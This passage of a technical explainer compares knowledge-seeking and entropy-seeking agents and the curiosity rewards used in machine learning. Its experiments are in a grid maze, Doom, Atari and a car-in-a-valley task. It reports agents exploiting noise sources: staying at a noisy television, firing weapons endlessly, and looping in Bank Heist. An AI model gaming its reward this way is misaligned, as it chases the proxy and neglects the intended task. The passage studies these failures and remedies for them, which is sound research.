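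Other failures are harmless. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a case in which no Markov reward can rank one policy above another because the two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. They behave identically, so a designer has little reason to want one ranked higher.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Another difficulty is that information gain depends on the agent's beliefs, while the usual reward in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) depends on the true state of the world and the agent's action. The agent in a POMDP cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. Its expected reward for an action is the average of the action's expected rewards in each state, weighted by these probabilities.

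A reward that depends only on the state of the world and the agent's action cannot directly favour certainty. Suppose a machine has to find out whether a pump is sound or faulty. If it earns 0 when it is certain either way, it must also earn 0 when it thinks the two equally likely. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López et al., 2010) removed this restriction by making the reward a function of the agent's beliefs. In this model, called the rho-POMDP, the machine can earn 0 when it is certain and −1 when it thinks the two equally likely.

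This reward is curved, like the entropy in the two-button case, but it does not violate independence. The agent's history determines its beliefs, so each history still has one score. The curve affects these scores, but the agent still averages them in the ordinary way.

Agents with different priors can receive different rewards for the same percept, so a designer who asks for information gain without fixing the prior has not fully specified the goal.

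The choice of hypotheses matters just as much. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes an agent whose predictions depend on an unknown number only through its sign, so the agent can learn only whether the number is positive or negative. If it initially considered both signs equally likely, data that revealed the number to ten decimal places would give it only 1 bit of information.

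A designer who includes every computable environment in the prior must still choose how to weight them, and a bad choice can leave an agent stuck. Aslanides reports a theorem by Leike and Hutter that, for almost any policy, one can construct a prior that gives every such environment some weight but makes a reward-seeking agent stick to that policy for as long as it expects a modest reward from it. The theorem does not show that an information-seeking agent would get stuck in the same way.

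### Two formulas for information gain

Even with the prior and hypotheses fixed, the designer has to choose between the entropy drop and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that the machine is 90% sure that its pump is sound, and has a test that gives the right answer nine times in ten whether the pump is sound or faulty. If the test reports a fault, the machine's beliefs move from 90/10 to 50/50. Its uncertainty rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, so the entropy drop is −0.53 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

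½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) = +0.74 bits.

| Test result | Probability under the mixture | Credence that the pump is sound afterwards | Entropy drop (bits) | Kullback–Leibler gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.18 | 0.500 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| No fault | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Average | – | 0.900 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

As before, the two formulas agree on average, so an agent that plans with its own mixture would value the test equally under either.

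The two measures can give different results in trial-and-error training, because a training algorithm learns from scores that actually occur. Suppose every pump in training is faulty, but the machine starts each time with its mistaken 90/10 prior. The test then reports a fault nine times in ten. Its average score is −0.44 bits by the entropy drop and +0.67 bits by the Kullback–Leibler gain. If skipping the test scored 0, training on the entropy drop would teach the machine to skip a test that usually moved its belief closer to the truth.

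The entropy drop also depends on how the designer lists the hypotheses. Suppose the agent watching the coin has 1,024 differently worded copies of the hypothesis that the coin is fair, which all make the same predictions and equally share a credence of one half. Tails shifts credence towards these copies, so the agent's entropy rises from 6 bits to 8.98, and the entropy drop from tails is −2.98 bits instead of 0.350. The Kullback–Leibler gain from tails is still 0.350 bits, and the expected gain from a flip is still 0.147 bits under both formulas.

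#### Adding the gains over time

If every step counts equally, the entropy drops add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. The total for the machine with the pump can therefore never exceed 0.469 bits, whatever the machine observes.

Kullback–Leibler gains do not add up in this way. Suppose that the test reports a fault and a second test reports no fault, which returns the machine's beliefs to 90/10. The entropy drops are −0.531 and +0.531 bits, which cancel. The Kullback–Leibler gains are 0.737 and 0.531 bits, which total 1.268 bits, but the gain measured directly from the first belief to the last is zero.

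Sun and colleagues illustrate the gap with 1,000 samples from a source with three possible outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rose throughout, while the gain measured from the original prior rose and fell. They conclude that these gains add up only in expectation. Before the agent sees any results, its expected gain from two tests together equals its expected gain from the first plus the expected further gain from the second.

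That is enough for planning, because at any moment the agent's expected total gain from the original prior equals its gain so far plus its expected further gain. Nothing it does can change the gain so far, so the policy that is best for the remaining steps is also best for the whole lifespan. Unlike the agent with the coin and the two buttons, an agent with a fixed lifespan can therefore rescore its options at every step and still have no reason to abandon an optimal plan halfway through.

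Sun and colleagues point out that this result comes from the form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and need not hold for other measures of learning. If the agent's reward were the absolute change in its credence, for example, it could get more reward from evidence that moved its credence back and forth than from a single test that led directly to the same final credence.

The calculation still takes a lot of computing power. An agent with two actions and two possible percepts at each step must consider over a million branches to plan ten steps ahead. Sun and colleagues describe long-range planning as infeasible without approximations.

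### How little coherence rules out

Satisfying the axioms does less to recommend an objective than it may seem. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind. Shah concluded that the axioms alone do not show that an intelligent agent will pursue goals in any recognisable sense.

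Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He distinguished preferences over states of the world from preferences over the whole course of events. Consistent preferences over states would constrain behaviour, but they leave out much of what people and machines might care about. Any behaviour fits some set of preferences over whole courses of events.

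Information maximisation needs the more permissive kind of preferences, those over histories. Suppose an agent pays to travel from one observatory to another, looks through the telescope, and pays to travel back. If it cared only about its location, it would have paid twice and gained nothing. But its history now contains new observations, so the trip makes sense as a way to gain information. However, an observer could defend almost any other round trip by supposing that the agent valued something in its history.

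Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepted that one can describe any behaviour as maximising something, but argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to change. Over time, this could push agents towards pursuing goals consistently, even if the axioms do not require it.

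Grace's argument applies well to the agent that kept paying to toss its coin, which would have a reason to adopt a steadier goal, such as variety within its own history. An agent that maximises information gain under a fixed prior has no such inconsistency to correct, but Shah's twitching robot doesn't have one either.

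## How does seeking knowledge differ from seeking entropy?

Entropy and information gain can both serve as utility functions, but agents that maximise them behave alike only in a deterministic world. In 2011, Orseau proposed agents that seek percepts to which their mixture of hypotheses assigns low probability. These agents fail in noisy worlds, and in 2013 Orseau et al. introduced an agent that seeks information about which of its hypotheses is true.

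### Surprise as evidence

Orseau placed his first agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that weights programs as AIXI does but takes no actions. The agent acts on its predictions, as AIXI does, but does not collect rewards.

Looking for improbable percepts is a way of looking for informative experiments if every hypothesis is deterministic, meaning that it predicts exactly one percept after each action. Suppose an agent has eight equally credible hypotheses and sees a percept that only two of them predicted. The percept had a mixture probability of 2/8, so its surprisal is 2 bits. It rules out the other six hypotheses, which reduces the agent's uncertainty by the same amount, from 3 bits to 1. Surprisal still equals the Kullback–Leibler information gain when the credences are unequal, because Bayes' rule divides the credence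 of every surviving hypothesis by the same number, the percept's mixture probability ξ(e).

Aslanides and colleagues call the agent that scores −ξ(e) Square-KSA and the one that scores −log₂ ξ(e) Shannon-KSA, where KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent. The names come from the agents' expected scores. Square-KSA's is minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and Shannon-KSA's is the Shannon entropy. The two scores differ most for rare percepts. If a percept's probability drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, its Square score rises by less than 0.001, but its Shannon score doubles from about 10 bits to 20.

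An agent that plans ahead applies the same idea to whole sequences of percepts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define the value of a policy to Shannon-KSA as

V_H = −Σ ξ(x) log₂ ξ(x), summed over all x.

Here x is one possible sequence of percepts from the next step to the end of the agent's lifetime. The mixture gives x probability ξ(x), based on the history so far and the actions the policy would take. The agent follows the policy with the highest V_H, the policy whose results it finds hardest to predict.

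### Noise and uncertainty

An agent that seeks entropy may prefer observations from which it learns nothing, as when it can choose one of two coins to flip several times. It knows that one coin is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, which it considers equally likely. The first flip of either coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For the trick coin, that flip reveals which kind it is, so later flips have no entropy. Every flip of the fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, so the agent will choose the fair coin even though flipping it reveals nothing new about the coin.

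The information-seeking agent of Orseau et al., known as KL-KSA after Kullback and Leibler, avoids this by comparing the mixture with each hypothesis separately. In Leike and Hutter's version, apart from a technical adjustment to the mixture, the value of a policy is

V_I = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(x) log₂ (ν(x)/ξ(x)),

where the first sum runs over hypotheses and the second over percept sequences. The weight w(ν) is the agent's current credence in hypothesis ν, and ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the sequence x. The logarithm is positive when ν gave x a higher probability than the mixture did, and negative when it gave x a lower one. If all the hypotheses make the same predictions, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm equals 0, so the policy is worth nothing however random its results are.

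Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference of two logarithms gives

V_I = V_H − Σ w(ν) H(ν),

where H(ν) is the entropy that the percepts would still have if ν were true and the agent knew it. This last term is the noise. The entropy-seeker's value is therefore the information gain plus the noise, and the agent has no way to separate them because it calculates its value from ξ alone. In a deterministic world H(ν) is zero for every hypothesis, so Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA value every policy equally.

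Suppose the machine that is 90% sure its pump is sound can either run a test that always gives the right answer or flip a coin that it knows is fair. The test result has an entropy of 0.469 bits, all of which is information, because the result removes the machine's uncertainty about the pump. The coin flip has more entropy, at 1 bit, but provides no information.

| Agent | Value of flipping the fair coin | Value of running the test |
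|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA | −0.50 | −0.82 |
| Shannon-KSA | 1.00 | 0.469 |
| KL-KSA | 0 | 0.469 |

Both entropy-seekers flip the coin, and the information-seeker runs the test. Giving Shannon-KSA more time does not change its choice. Over 100 steps, flipping the coin every time is worth 100 bits, and using one of those steps for the test would reduce the total to 99.469.

Shannon-KSA would even value the test more if it were less accurate:

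| How often the test is right | Entropy of the result (bits) | Information about the pump (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.680 | 0.211 | 0.469 |
| 50% of the time | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

A yes-or-no test that is right only half the time gives results as unpredictable as a fair coin's, but no information about what it tests. An agent that seeks entropy would still choose it over an accurate test with more predictable results.

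Entropy-seekers run informative tests when these offer more entropy than the available noise. A test that identified which of eight equally likely faults a pump had would be worth 3 bits, more than the 1 bit from a coin flip. But noise can easily offer more than the test, since a screen of 1,000 random black or white pixels supplies 1,000 bits per frame. According to Aslanides, a source will trap an entropy-seeker if it has so many equally likely percepts that each is less probable than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. An agent that could build such a source itself would have one kind of delusion box.

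### The agents in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested all three agents in a simulated maze on a 10 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves one tile or stands still. It perceives only its reward and which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. The reward is −1 for walking onto an empty tile, −10 for hitting a wall, and 100 with a probability of 0.75 at each step on a "dispenser" tile. A dispenser otherwise looks like an empty tile. Knowledge-seeking agents do not try to collect these rewards, but they can learn from them where the dispenser is.

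The agents could not calculate their values exactly, so they planned six steps ahead and estimated the value of each action from 600 simulated futures. Each configuration had 50 runs.

In his thesis, Aslanides describes an experiment in which a tile next to the starting position produced random percepts. Both entropy-seekers stopped exploring and stayed with the noise, while the information-seeker ignored it and explored normally.

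Another experiment had a dispenser but no special noise source. Aslanides gave the agents two sets of hypotheses. With the narrow set, an agent knew the maze's layout and had to learn only which tile held the dispenser. With the broad set, it also had to learn where the walls were, and it held separate beliefs about each tile. The table shows the average percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

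| Agent | Narrow set of hypotheses | Broad set of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The narrow set gives only weak evidence for the information-seeker. Once an agent finds the dispenser, it has resolved everything its hypotheses left uncertain. The dispenser is then the only source of randomness in the maze, so the entropy-seekers stay there. The information-seeker expects to learn nothing from any action, so it chooses at random and wanders into some new tiles. Aslanides attributes at least part of the information-seeker's lead to this wandering.

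The result with the broad set is more convincing, because an agent that finds the dispenser learns nothing about the tiles it has not visited. Aslanides and colleagues illustrate a run in which the information-seeker found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimate of how likely that tile was to give a reward.

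The gap between the two entropy-seekers is probably due more to the planning method than to their goals. The planner has to scale its estimates by the highest possible utility, but Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so the researchers had to choose an arbitrary one. Aslanides suggests that setting the limit too low made the agent seek extremely improbable percepts, while setting it too high made it plan badly.

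With the narrow set, both entropy-seekers also collected more reward than an agent trying to maximise reward. This happened because the maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward, and it would not happen if the noise came from somewhere else. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeker did so badly, and thought a bug in the planner was possible but unlikely.

The information-seeker explores better than a reward-seeker, but it needs more computation to plan. To score each simulated step, it has to calculate the entropy of its credences in all its hypotheses. In Aslanides's implementation, this makes its worst-case planning time grow with the square of the number of hypotheses, while a reward-seeker's grows in direct proportion to that number.

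### The alarm and the display

The maze results depend on the planner as well as on the agents' goals. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) avoids the dependence on a planner by deriving the best policies for each goal mathematically.

They imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. Its first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play mode does not reveal this, but the display stays on and shows digits that the agent controls, in colours that change at random. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

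Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA both choose play mode, however much they discount the future. The first action has four equally likely results in either mode, so it is worth 2 bits to Shannon-KSA. After that, play mode supplies another bit each time the display selects a colour, while inspection mode leaves the display blank.

Viteri and colleagues also give a reason, independent of the agent's prior, to say that inspection mode provides more knowledge. They ask whether one agent could use its own history to imitate another agent's. An agent in inspection mode can imitate play mode, because it knows the rule for the colours and can toss its own coins. An agent in play mode cannot imitate the answer that inspection gives, because after any finite period of silence the alarm may still ring later or may never ring, and any rule for guessing which will be wrong at least half the time in one of these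 cases.

An information-seeker does better here, but not under every version of its goal. Inspection mode gives it more information over any finite period, and discounting also favours inspection because the answer comes at the start. Over an endless future without discounting, both modes give 2 bits in total under the prior that Viteri and colleagues use. An agent in play mode will eventually either hear the alarm or become almost certain that it will never ring, so it has no reason to prefer the quicker answer. Viteri and colleagues prove that this kind of tie cannot arise when the agent considers only finitely many possible worlds and gives each some credence, because a policy that provides strictly more knowledge in their sense then always has higher undiscounted information gain. The theorem does not cover the alarm because there are infinitely many possible delays.

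### What the theorems guarantee

In a 2011 paper, Orseau proved that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for certain ways of weighting the future. This means that the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available in its true environment shrinks to zero with probability 1. Leike and Hutter report that both the entropy-seeker and the information-seeker have this property in all deterministic computable environments. Aslanides credits Orseau with a further theorem that covers the information-seeker in noisy environments.

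AIXI has no such guarantee. Aslanides explains that it eventually rates its current policy as good enough and stops giving up reward to explore, and that in some environments this leaves it permanently a fixed amount below the best possible value.

Each agent is optimal by its own measure. An entropy-seeker that settled in front of a screen of static might well be seeking entropy optimally. The theorem is useful in a deterministic world because entropy and information are the same there.

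Orseau et al. also prove that an information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that concerns knowledge more directly. A reward-seeker with a good prior eventually learns how well its own policy works, but if it always presses button A, it may never find out what button B does. Roughly speaking, an information-seeker cannot stay ignorant about B in this way. As long as its credible hypotheses make different predictions about B, it expects to learn something by pressing it, and it has no competing goal.

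Even this does not mean the agent ends up with a single hypothesis. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can distinguish it from the hypothesis that they will stay green, and there is always another hypothesis that puts the change later.

The theorems also don't limit how long learning takes. An asymptotically optimal agent can still take a very long time to learn, depending on the environment. Aslanides adds that any policy counts as asymptotically optimal once it has led the agent into an inescapable trap, since no other policy could do better from there. But Orseau et al. show separately that the information-seeker avoids such traps.

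#### How close a computer can get

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the fact that AIXI is not computable "the big crux" of that theory. Knowledge-seeking agents that use the same prior have the same problem, but Leike and Hutter show that it is less severe for agents that need not be perfect. For any margin of error and any finite lifetime, there is a "limit computable" policy whose value is within that margin of the best. This means that a program can make a series of guesses about which action to take and eventually settle on the one the policy prescribes. However, the program never indicates when it has reached its final guess.

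The margin of error matters because two actions may have exactly equal values. An agent could then keep improving its estimates of both without ever learning whether one is higher. With a margin of error, it can take either action once it knows that their values differ by less than the margin.

For exactly optimal policies, Leike and Hutter prove only the weaker result that a computer could find them by successive guesses if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a given program will stop. They leave open whether this result can be improved, but expect that it cannot.

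#### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can identify and remove all the hypotheses that stop making predictions. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1, which can mislead an entropy-seeker even in a world without noise.

Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that has two equally credible hypotheses and two actions. Action α produces a 0 under the first hypothesis and a 1 under the second, each with probability 0.1. Otherwise the world ends and the agent receives no percept. Action β produces a 0 with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses, and otherwise the world ends. The agent can learn which hypothesis is true only by taking α.

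The mixture gives each of α's percepts a probability of 0.05 and β's only percept a probability of 0.5. The entropy formula then gives

- α: −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.432
- β: −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5

so the entropy-seeker chooses β and learns nothing. The usual remedy is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Action α then has two equally likely percepts and is worth 1 bit, while β has one certain percept and is worth nothing. An information-seeker would choose correctly in this example even without rescaling, since the formula for V_I gives α a value of 0.1 bits and β a value of 0.

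Rescaling makes the agent disregard the chance that the world ends, which is 90% for α and 50% for β. This would be reckless if the missing probability represented a real danger, but Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's actual chance of death.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The learning guarantees require a countable set of hypotheses, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set of all computable environments is countable because each environment can be specified by a finite program. The guarantees also require the true environment to be among the hypotheses, which Aslanides calls the only strong assumption in this approach.

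An information-seeker can become confidently wrong if this assumption fails. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it lands heads 90% of the time, and gives them equal credence. The coin actually lands heads 70% of the time. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the agent will favour the fair coin by about 1,260 to 1. It will then expect to learn almost nothing from further flips and will seek information elsewhere, even though both hypotheses are false. It cannot detect the mistake from its score, which measures how much its beliefs have changed, not whether they have become more accurate.

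Including every computable environment among the hypotheses makes this kind of mistake less likely, but it leaves out worlds that contain another universal agent, because such an agent is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the set of hypotheses using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The truth still has to be among the hypotheses, but the paper proves that it is, even when several such agents try to predict one another.

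*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent called AIQI that predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without any hypotheses about its environment. But AIQI still needs a form of the same assumption, because its set of possible predictors must contain the true distribution of rewards under its own policy, and that policy depends on its predictions.

Wyeth and Hutter explore a more radical alternative based on imprecise probability, in which a reasoner who does not know enough to settle on one probability distribution keeps a set of them. Such a reasoner need not assume that any of its original hypotheses is true. When some hypotheses stop predicting, the agent treats the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, rather than as a chance of death. However, Wyeth and Hutter say that guarantees of learning are hard to obtain in such a general setting.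 *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) finds that agents with a related kind of imprecise belief do better than ordinary reinforcement learners in the worst case.

Imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probability distributions, would complicate an information-seeker's goal. The same coin flip can give a different information gain under each distribution, so the designer would have to decide whether the agent should maximise the smallest gain, the largest, or something in between.

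## What do the curiosity rewards of machine learning measure?

The ideal information-seeking agent must calculate how each percept changes its credence in every hypothesis, and no agent that learns from camera images can do this exactly. Machine-learning researchers instead use "curiosity" rewards that take less computation. Some of these approximate information gain, but others measure entropy, novelty or the randomness of the agent's own behaviour.

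Researchers usually add a curiosity reward to the reward for some task. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze learns nothing until it happens to get there, so the curiosity reward encourages it to explore in the meantime.

We can compare these rewards by applying them to an agent that sees 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. After thousands of flips, the agent has nothing left to learn from the coin, so a measure of information gain should be close to zero.

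### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's error in predicting its next percept. A neural network predicts that percept from the current one and the agent's action, and the reward is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual percept. In a predictable world, the error is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the network trains on them, so the agent moves on to other unfamiliar places.

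If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, the best guess for the coin is 0.5, so an agent rewarded with its squared prediction error earns 0.25 for every flip, forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) defines the reward as the surprisal of the percept, which makes prediction error a practical version of the entropy-seeker's goal. The squared error used in practice matches surprisal only if the agent assumes that all noise has the same spread. Squared error also depends on units. If heads were coded as 100 instead of 1, each flip would earn 2,500, although its entropy would still be 1 bit.

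In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to remove irrelevant noise by changing what the agent predicts. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze, whose motion it could never predict pixel by pixel. Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), trains a network to identify which action the agent took between two consecutive percepts. The leaves do not help with this, so training does not push the network to represent them. The agent then predicts the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

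"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested ICM in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, with the goal at least 270 steps from the start. An agent without curiosity never learned to reach the goal, while the ICM agent learned to reach it every time. The ICM agent still reached it when white noise covered 40% of its view, but an agent that predicted pixels struggled with the noise.

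Burda and colleagues then trained agents on curiosity alone, without any game reward, in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games. Agents that used the ICM features still collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Another curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curiosity-driven agents played both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

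Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked because game designers guide players through a series of new experiences. Losing a life also sends the agent back to the start, which it can already predict well. The good behaviour therefore came partly from the games, and an agent with the same reward might behave worse in a world that nobody had designed for it.

### The noisy television

In a common thought experiment, a curious agent stays in front of a television showing static because it can never predict the next picture. Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they built a maze to test for it.

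The maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Without a curiosity reward, it never found the goal, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, as measured by the reward for reaching the goal, both with the ICM features and with features from a network with random weights. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently when the experiment ran for long enough. The reward for reaching the goal may have helped draw them away from the screen, and an agent rewarded only for prediction error would not have had that help.

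ICM coped with white noise but failed with the television, because the agent controlled the channel. A new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so a network trained to identify the agent's actions is likely to learn to represent the screen.

Agents have fallen into similar traps without a television. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ICM agent in a maze learned to keep firing its weapon, which created interesting pictures for it to look at. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes another case in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes. The banks move at random whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. A curious agent learned to go in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite,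 because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it explored less of the maze.

### Remedies for noise

**Subtracting the noise.** Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next percept and the size of its own error, then subtract the expected error from the reward. For the coin, the actual and expected errors are both 0.25, so the reward is zero. In simple grid worlds, a television that the agent could switch on greatly reduced exploration when the reward was ordinary prediction error, but had almost no effect with this method. However, a curious agent seeks out places unlike those it has seen, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that the noise estimate may be unreliable there.

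*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the world, a model too simple for the problem, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. The paper's method, RND, avoids the second and third by having the agent predict something that is never random.

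In random network distillation (RND), a "target" network with fixed random weights turns each percept into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the same percept. The reward is the second network's prediction error. A coin produces only two percepts, so the second network soon learns the numbers for both and the reward disappears. RND thus measures how unfamiliar a percept is, whether or not the agent could have predicted it.

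RND became known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The previous best methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the first level's 24 rooms. The best RND agent often found 22. But static can produce new pictures indefinitely, and each is unfamiliar even though the target network's output for it is fixed. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a television could still trap RND agents, and suggest that this happens when the television has many pictures to show. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the size of the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

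**Disagreement.** Another remedy is to train several networks to predict the next percept and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) used five networks with different starting weights and different samples of the data. All five eventually predict 0.5 for the coin, so their disagreement falls to zero. In a repeat of the television experiment, the agent did better than one rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. A robot arm given the disagreement reward touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random movements.

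Disagreement is close to information gain, because the agent can learn which model is right from an observation only if the models predict different things. But disagreement doesn't account for noise in the observation, which limits how much the agent can learn. Suppose the models' predictions follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, so that the disagreement reward is 1 regardless of the noise. One observation provides about 3.3 bits of information about which prediction is right if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only about 0.007 bits if the standard deviation is 10.

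*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) combined a learned model of the world with a reward for disagreement between models' predictions. The reward depends only on those predictions, so an agent can calculate it for places it has not yet visited.

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates information gain directly. Its agent predicts percepts with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a bell curve of possible values instead of a single one. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old set of curves to the new one. After thousands of coin flips, another flip hardly moves the curves, so the reward is close to zero.

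VIME treats the weights as independent and estimates each update in a single step. It also divides each reward by a typical recent reward, so the result is a relative amount, not a number of bits. In three simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as driving a car out of a valley, VIME did much better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions, which almost never succeeded.

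VIME approximates information gain more closely than ICM does, but a closer approximation does not always produce a better explorer. VIME scored only 46% in the Doom maze where ICM scored 100%, although the two used different learning algorithms. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes methods like VIME as theoretically appealing but computationally demanding and hard to use with images.

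### Counts and entropy

An older approach counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives it a bonus of, say, 1/√n on the nth visit. This works for a small maze but not for most agents with bodies or cameras. Houthooft and colleagues calculate that a simulated walking robot with 26 measurements and controls, each divided into just ten ranges, would need a table with 10²⁶ entries.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the table with a model that estimates how common each state is. Suppose the model gives a state probability ψ, and would give it ψ′ after seeing it once more. As *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, the "pseudo-count" is then

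N = ψ(1 − ψ′)/(ψ′ − ψ).

If the agent has seen a state twice in 100 steps, ψ is 2/100, ψ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. The advantage is that a state the agent has never visited can have a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

The logarithm of ψ′/ψ, known as the prediction gain, approximates information gain and is roughly 1/N. After 100 visits the prediction gain is about 0.01, while a bonus of 1/√N is still 0.1. According to the 2016 paper, agents rewarded in proportion to immediate information gain explore too little to guarantee nearly optimal performance on a task. This is a weakness if curiosity is a means to some other reward, but not if information is the only goal.

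Counts work well for a coin, because it has only two faces. Static is harder, since a table of counts records every new picture as a first visit, and a pseudo-count helps only if its model generalises across static images. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), pseudo-counts nevertheless matched newer bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, scoring 5,000 points, although that comparison used a simplified version of RND.

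Other methods reward the entropy of the states that the agent visits, which encourages it to spread its time evenly across them. No fixed reward can express this kind of outcome entropy, so engineers use a bonus that changes as the agent's behaviour does. If the picture on a television counts as part of the state, the agent can raise its score by changing channels.

A bonus for policy entropy instead rewards the agent for choosing actions more randomly. An agent that chooses evenly between two buttons gets 1 bit even if both buttons do nothing. The bonus depends only on the agent's own behaviour, so it does not in any sense measure the information the agent receives. It is useful because an agent that tries different actions is less likely to settle too early on a poor policy.

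### Exploration by learning progress

Hou and colleagues still call exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. Their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), rewards the agent for improvements in its predictions. The reward is the logarithm of the error expected from the previous version of the prediction model, minus the logarithm of the current version's error. Once the model has finished learning about the coin, updates no longer change its average error, so the average reward is zero. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues had considered learning progress as a remedy for noise, but knew of no practical way to measure it. LPM measures it by training a second network to estimate the previous version's error.

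Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The theorem sets no upper limit on the reward, so it could still be much larger than the information gain.

The comparison of methods used a simulation of a car in a valley, with the car's possible positions and speeds divided into 100 regions. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers as its percept. The table gives the percentage of regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

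| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in ICM features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |

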